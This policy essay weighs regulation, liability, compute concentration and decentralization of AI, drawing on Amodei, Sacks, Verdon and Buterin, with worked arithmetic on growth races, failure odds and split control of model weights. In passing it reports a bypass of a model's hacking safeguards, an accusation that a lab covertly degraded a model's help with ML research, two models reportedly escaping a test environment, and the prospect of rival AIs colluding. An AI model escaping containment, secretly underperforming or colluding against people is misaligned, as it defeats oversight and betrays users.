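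In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined legislation for frontier laboratories that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an investor, adviser to President Trump and his former AI czar, dismissed it as "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

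Sacks had given a more specific reason in October, about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. Sacks conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The arithmetic supports this warning. If computing gets 30% cheaper each year, a training run that costs $50 million today will cost about $8 million in five years, and a fixed threshold will cover far smaller firms. That is a good reason to raise the threshold regularly rather than do without one.

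Sacks had complained that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", and Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. This addresses the fear of stagnation better than the fear of capture, since an industry can thrive with very few firms. Aviation is safe and profitable, and two companies make most of the world's large airliners. Noah (2026) is more useful, arguing in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that regulation is necessary but Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. Amodei's commercial interest is a reason to check his proposals closely, but it doesn't make outside testing a bad idea, just as Andreessen's investments don't make competition a bad idea.

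Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that concern about AI was "becoming a panic", and he wants product liability to keep developers in check instead of an approval regime. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe has already chosen strict liability, under rules that start on 9 December 2026.

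Liability fits Hayek's argument because it makes sellers pay for harm to third parties and draws on what victims know about their own injuries, so no official has to foresee them. It fails when the harm exceeds what the company responsible is worth. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $100 million. It would have reason to spend only about a hundredth of what the danger warrants on prevention. Mandatory insurance could narrow the gap, but after the largest disasters there may be no insurer able to pay, and perhaps no working court to order payment.

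### Do markets prevent monopolies?

Removing rules that favor large firms would help newcomers, but it might not keep the market open. Andreessen's claim that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels" holds only if new rivals can reach the frontier, and the cost of computing power may stop them.

In *Dylan Patel* (2026), an August episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel and the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel predicted that Anthropic and OpenAI would control most of the world's computing power by 2028. Two firms competing hard would not be a monopoly, but the mechanism the speakers describe could concentrate computing power without help from regulators. The two laboratories earn more from each chip than anyone else, so they can outbid others for more chips. Training also has economies of scale, and AI that helps to build better AI would widen the lead.

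The price of chips moves a scarce resource to whoever can use it most profitably, just as Hayek said the price of tin would. Hayek assumed that the resource would end up with many separate users. He described monopoly as a halfway house between central planning and competition, which many people talk about "but which few like when they see it".

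## The argument that many AIs keep one another in check

Verdon has as much reason as any regulator to worry if two laboratories end up with most of the world's computing power, because he most fears a large capability gap between the strongest AI and those available to everyone else. He told Hsu that a party far enough ahead could model how everyone else thinks and then "engineer consent for anything", so that democracy would be an illusion even though people still voted.

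He doesn't trust a central authority to prevent this, even if good people set it up. In his view, concentrated power attracts the people who most want it, and they push the idealists aside. He calls Amodei a good person but thinks someone less honest could take over Anthropic and inherit its models. He is applying to AI the warning about corrupted "root nodes" from *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. In a decentralized network, someone who captures one cell controls only that cell, and the others can outgrow it.

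Guillaume Verdon wants to spread AI until nobody is far ahead. Open source would spread the models, and everyone would eventually own a computer with a personal AI that learns from them and is under their control. He would protect this with free-speech rights for what AI systems write and a "Second Amendment" for computing power, by analogy with the American right to bear arms. He was already discussing the Second Amendment idea in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024).

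Verdon doesn't expect everyone to own a supercomputer, only a smaller gap in computing power between individuals and large organizations. A right to own chips would stop a government from banning them, which is one of his main fears, but it would do little to narrow that gap, just as the right to own rifles doesn't give Americans anything like their government's aircraft carriers. A person with one chip would still be far behind a data center with a million.

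### The Fable dispute

Hsu recorded the interview during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the company's models, and Verdon took it as proof. The dispute had been building for a while. Earlier in 2026, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. Officials seemed to fear that those skills would reach the wrong hands, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers.

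Anthropic then released another model, Fable. In the week of 16 June, the government tried to cut off access to it with an export-control order (The Cognitive Revolution, *AI:AM #3*, 2026). According to the blogger Mowshowitz in *AI #173*, the official reason was that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. The administration said Fable could return once Anthropic had fixed this. It was back online by 2 July, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights*.

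Verdon said that Anthropic had lost control of its own model. He said the government had used it for warfare against the company's wishes, and that other customers now couldn't have it. He told Hsu there would have been no dispute if OpenAI and xAI had also had Mythos-class models.

The episode shows that a government can take a leading model off the market very quickly, but it is harder to see how more rivals would have prevented that. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 easily found the same weaknesses that Fable had found in the government's example. Officials acted against Anthropic even though Fable was hardly ahead of those models in the ability they objected to. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* called the clash inevitable, because if this model wasn't powerful enough to justify drastic action, a later one would be. If that is right,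 more Mythos-class models might only have led the government to issue more orders.

Verdon has better evidence in Anthropic's own conduct. He accuses the company of quietly making Fable unhelpful for machine-learning research, which he calls sabotage. Another critic, quoted in Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*, complained that by a pause in AI research Anthropic had "meant pause *your* AI research". Whatever its motives, a leading company that restricts help others could use to catch up is doing what Verdon says a leader will do.

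### Do rivals stay close?

A balance of power lasts only if nobody pulls away. Buterin told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that this depends on how AI grows. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, a system that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. If growth is faster than exponential, as it might be once AI improves AI, a small lead widens. A simple equation for growth of this kind is

dx/dt = x²

where x is capability and t is time. Doubling x makes it grow four times as fast. Starting from x₀, capability reaches x₀ / (1 − x₀t), so two systems that start at 1.0 and 1.1 develop like this:

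| Time | Follower | Leader | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 times |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 times |
| 0.9 | 10 | 110 | 11 times |

For most of this period the race looks close. Shortly after 0.9 the leader's capability becomes infinite, which is impossible, so a shortage of chips, power or ideas must eventually slow its growth. Nobody knows whether that will happen before or after the leader can dominate the rest. Buterin's worst case is a sudden jump, in which the first laboratory to find a large improvement uses it to find all the other improvements.

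The equation leaves out copying. Researchers change jobs, methods leak, and followers can train on a leader's outputs. On 31 July 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) wrote that Kimi K3 had shown open-weight models could stand "toe-to-toe" with the best closed ones. This supports Verdon's case, since followers had caught up without anyone forcing the leaders to share.

The gap in power between a leader and a follower can grow even if the follower's lag stays short and steady. If the leader's capability doubles every year, it is 19% more capable than a follower three months behind. If its capability doubles every month, it is eight times as capable. Laboratories may also withhold their strongest models, so comparing publicly available models may understate the gap.

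The supply of open models is fragile too. In June, the podcast Unsupervised Learning warned that open-weight models near the frontier might be disappearing, as Meta and the Chinese laboratories pulled back. Kimi K3 soon made that worry look premature, but the supply still depends on a few companies choosing to give away something very expensive, and Verdon has no way to make them continue. Buterin proposes one in his essay "Balance of Power", where he calls for "mandatory diffusion". U.Today's *Ethereum's Buterin Reveals How to Fight 'Soulless' Centralization* describes this as forcing closed systems to open up and work with others. Imposing that on the largest companies in the world would take a strong government.

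People who own a model also need hardware that can run it. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the main benefits of open source, such as privacy and a service that can't vanish, apply only to models small enough to run on consumer hardware. Verdon hopes that Extropic's chips will produce 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. That could make a personal AI good enough to spot a scam or check a contract, but it wouldn't close the gap between personal AIs and those run in data centers, because data centers would buy the same chips.

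### Attack and defense

Even if rivals stay close in capability, they can all be in danger if attacking is much easier than defending. Verdon accepts that people will use AI to cause chaos, but says "the antidote to that is to have a better AI" guarding computer networks and other complex systems. He expects an endless contest between attackers and defenders.

In cybersecurity, a defender with a good model can find and repair a flaw before anyone exploits it, so defense can in principle keep up with attack. But every hospital and town council has to install the repair, and attackers can target those that haven't. Attackers can also download the open models that Verdon wants to spread.

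Removing a model's ability to recognize insecure code would also hurt defenders. Mowshowitz argued during the Fable dispute that nobody can separate this skill from writing secure code, since a model that is good at writing secure code must also be good at recognizing insecure code. This argument supports Verdon against anyone who hopes to release a model with only its harmless skills.

Mowshowitz and Verdon disagree completely about who should have the strongest model first. In early December 2026, US agencies and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that would withstand quantum computers, after advances in code-breaking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, wrote that new AI abilities could have "rather terrifying consequences", especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. He sees such a lead as a protection, while Verdon sees it as the greatest danger.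 If open models are six months behind, the leaders have about six months to find a flaw and warn people before everyone else can exploit it. But the public benefits only if the leader reports the flaw rather than using it, and Verdon's argument is that one day a leader will use it.

Biology is a harder case for him. A software company can send a fix to a million machines overnight, but vaccines take much longer. Scientists developed powerful COVID vaccines within a year, which Buterin rightly counts as a triumph, yet a virus can spread around the world in far less time, and a personal AI can't do much for someone who is already infected.

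### Would rival AIs stay rivals?

AIs can check one another only if they don't join forces. Verdon sees little danger of that, because current systems have "little to no interest in self-persistence". They start up, read some notes, do a bit of work and shut down. He grants that this could change and warns that people who threaten to unplug machines or bomb data centers might then provoke the war they fear.

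AI agents can cooperate without any wish to survive if a task is easier to do together. There is little evidence yet on whether systems from competing companies would do so. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, the host Sebastian Mallaby said OpenAI had confessed that two of its models escaped from their test environment, but that case didn't involve models from competing companies. The number of agents is also a poor measure of the number of rivals. Copies of one model share the same training, so a million copies of the most popular model may amount to only one rival.

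A balance among the strong may not protect the weak. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept a rough balance of power partly by dividing Poland among themselves, and by 1795 Poland no longer existed as a state. People much weaker than every AI could end up in Poland's position, even if no AI ever dominated the others.

Verdon's best reply is that people should own their AIs personally. If each AI is an extension of its owner, as he wants, AIs will disagree wherever their owners do and will have no shared reason to act against people. That would work if each AI were loyal to its owner, but making it loyal is the alignment problem, and having many AIs doesn't solve it.

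### One failure in a hundred

Even loyal, well-matched AIs will sometimes fail. Whether having many of them makes a disaster less likely depends on how many must fail to cause one. Suppose each AI has a 1% chance of failing badly. If 100 AIs fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, while the chance that all of them fail is 0.01¹⁰⁰, which is negligible.

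| Systems | At least one fails | All fail |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1% |
| 100, independent | 63% | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ |
| 100, with half of each one's risk from a shared flaw | 40% | 0.5% |

A hundred systems are far safer than one against a dictator who wants to control what everyone believes, because he has to subvert nearly all of them. They are far more dangerous when the threat is an engineered pandemic, which may take only one system to create. Verdon mostly has the dictator in mind and his opponents mostly have the pandemic, which largely explains why each side thinks the other reckless. The last row covers systems that share a weakness, as rival models partly do. A complete failure is then half as likely as with a single system, instead of practically impossible.

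Verdon could say that the other 99 systems would contain the one that failed. They might, but to bring the risk of an uncontained failure back down to 1%, they would need to stop about 99 failures in every 100. He would also reject the assumption that a central system has only a 1% chance of going wrong, since he says he can "pretty much guarantee" that self-interested people would take it over. If he is right, a single system would be a terrible safeguard against tyranny, though it could still protect people from a pandemic better than many competing systems would.

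The AIs may not need to be exactly equal in power. One speaker on The Cognitive Revolution suggested that people may not need every AI to be aligned, so long as good actors control most of the computing power. Unlike Verdon's plan, this one would favor a large gap in computing power if the good actors were ahead. It is unclear who would decide which actors are good.

### Buterin's alternative

Buterin shares Verdon's fear of concentrated power but doesn't assume that a balance will hold by itself. In *My techno-optimism* he proposed d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make people harder to attack or dominate. The d can stand for defensive, decentralization or differential. His first list of these technologies covered physical protection, defenses against disease, cybersecurity and tools for judging information. By the time of Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024), it also included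 decentralized AI and neurotechnology.

E/acc assumes that defense will keep pace with attack, while d/acc aims to make that true. Decentralization becomes much safer if a small country or a single household can protect itself cheaply, because it can then live alongside stronger neighbors. But Buterin conceded to 80,000 Hours that much of his list would matter most if powerful AI were 50 years away and might come too late if it were five.

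a16z crypto first aired Verdon and Buterin's debate about steering AI on 25 March, as *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). The show summed up e/acc as the view that we should go faster because "progress is the only path forward", and d/acc as the view that we must accelerate carefully or risk losing control. The two men discussed open source, open hardware and AI that runs locally, all of which they both favor.

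Verdon and Buterin differ more clearly in interviews elsewhere. Verdon told Hsu that people don't have the power to stop progress, and that he is at peace with every path it might take, including machines with no tie to humans. He thinks no regulation is best for now. Buterin worries that humans would become pets even if AI spared them and no tyrant took over, because whoever handed all decisions to machines would win any remaining competition. He wants to develop brain-computer interfaces so that people can become superintelligent themselves. He has also suggested that any AI regulation should exempt AI that runs on ordinary consumer hardware, which would still allow rules for the largest models.

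### Dividing central power

Buterin also gives a fair account of the case for central control, although it isn't his own view. On this view, a single controller could use a kill switch. It would also have no rivals to race, whereas five countries and companies that each hope to win would keep speeding up and taking more risks. The table above gives every system a 1% chance of failing, however many there are. If competition makes developers careless, each system's chance of failing would be higher with a hundred rivals than with one patient laboratory.

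The writer Scott Alexander has described a version of this called Plan C, in which laboratories that care about safety would seek a lead over less trusted ones and then push for a worldwide halt. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin replied in an essay that such a plan could cause mistrust even among careful laboratories. Each would presumably think itself the safest choice. He had told 80,000 Hours that many people in AI want to save the world but "especially want to be the one that does the saving".

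Hsu and Verdon object that central control would have to cover the whole planet, since a single holdout such as Singapore could carry on and win. This is true of a complete ban, which would have to reach every computer, but much less true of rules for the largest training runs, which need huge numbers of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. Buterin pointed to nuclear weapons, where countries accepted intrusive inspections because the inspectors' task was narrow, but he added that drawing such a clear line for AI is very hard.

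A central authority can also divide control among several parties. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) lists cryptographic checks and international oversight among Buterin's proposals. He also wants to split model weights so that no one party has a complete working copy. Suppose five parties each hold a key to a model, and the model runs only if at least three agree. If each party has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single keyholder.

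Dividing control among several keyholders is a good answer to the claim that central control fails completely once someone corrupts the center. But Verdon would quickly see that five keyholders who all answer to the same president offer no more protection than one. Keyholders in rival countries would be harder to corrupt together, but they might take too long to agree in an emergency.
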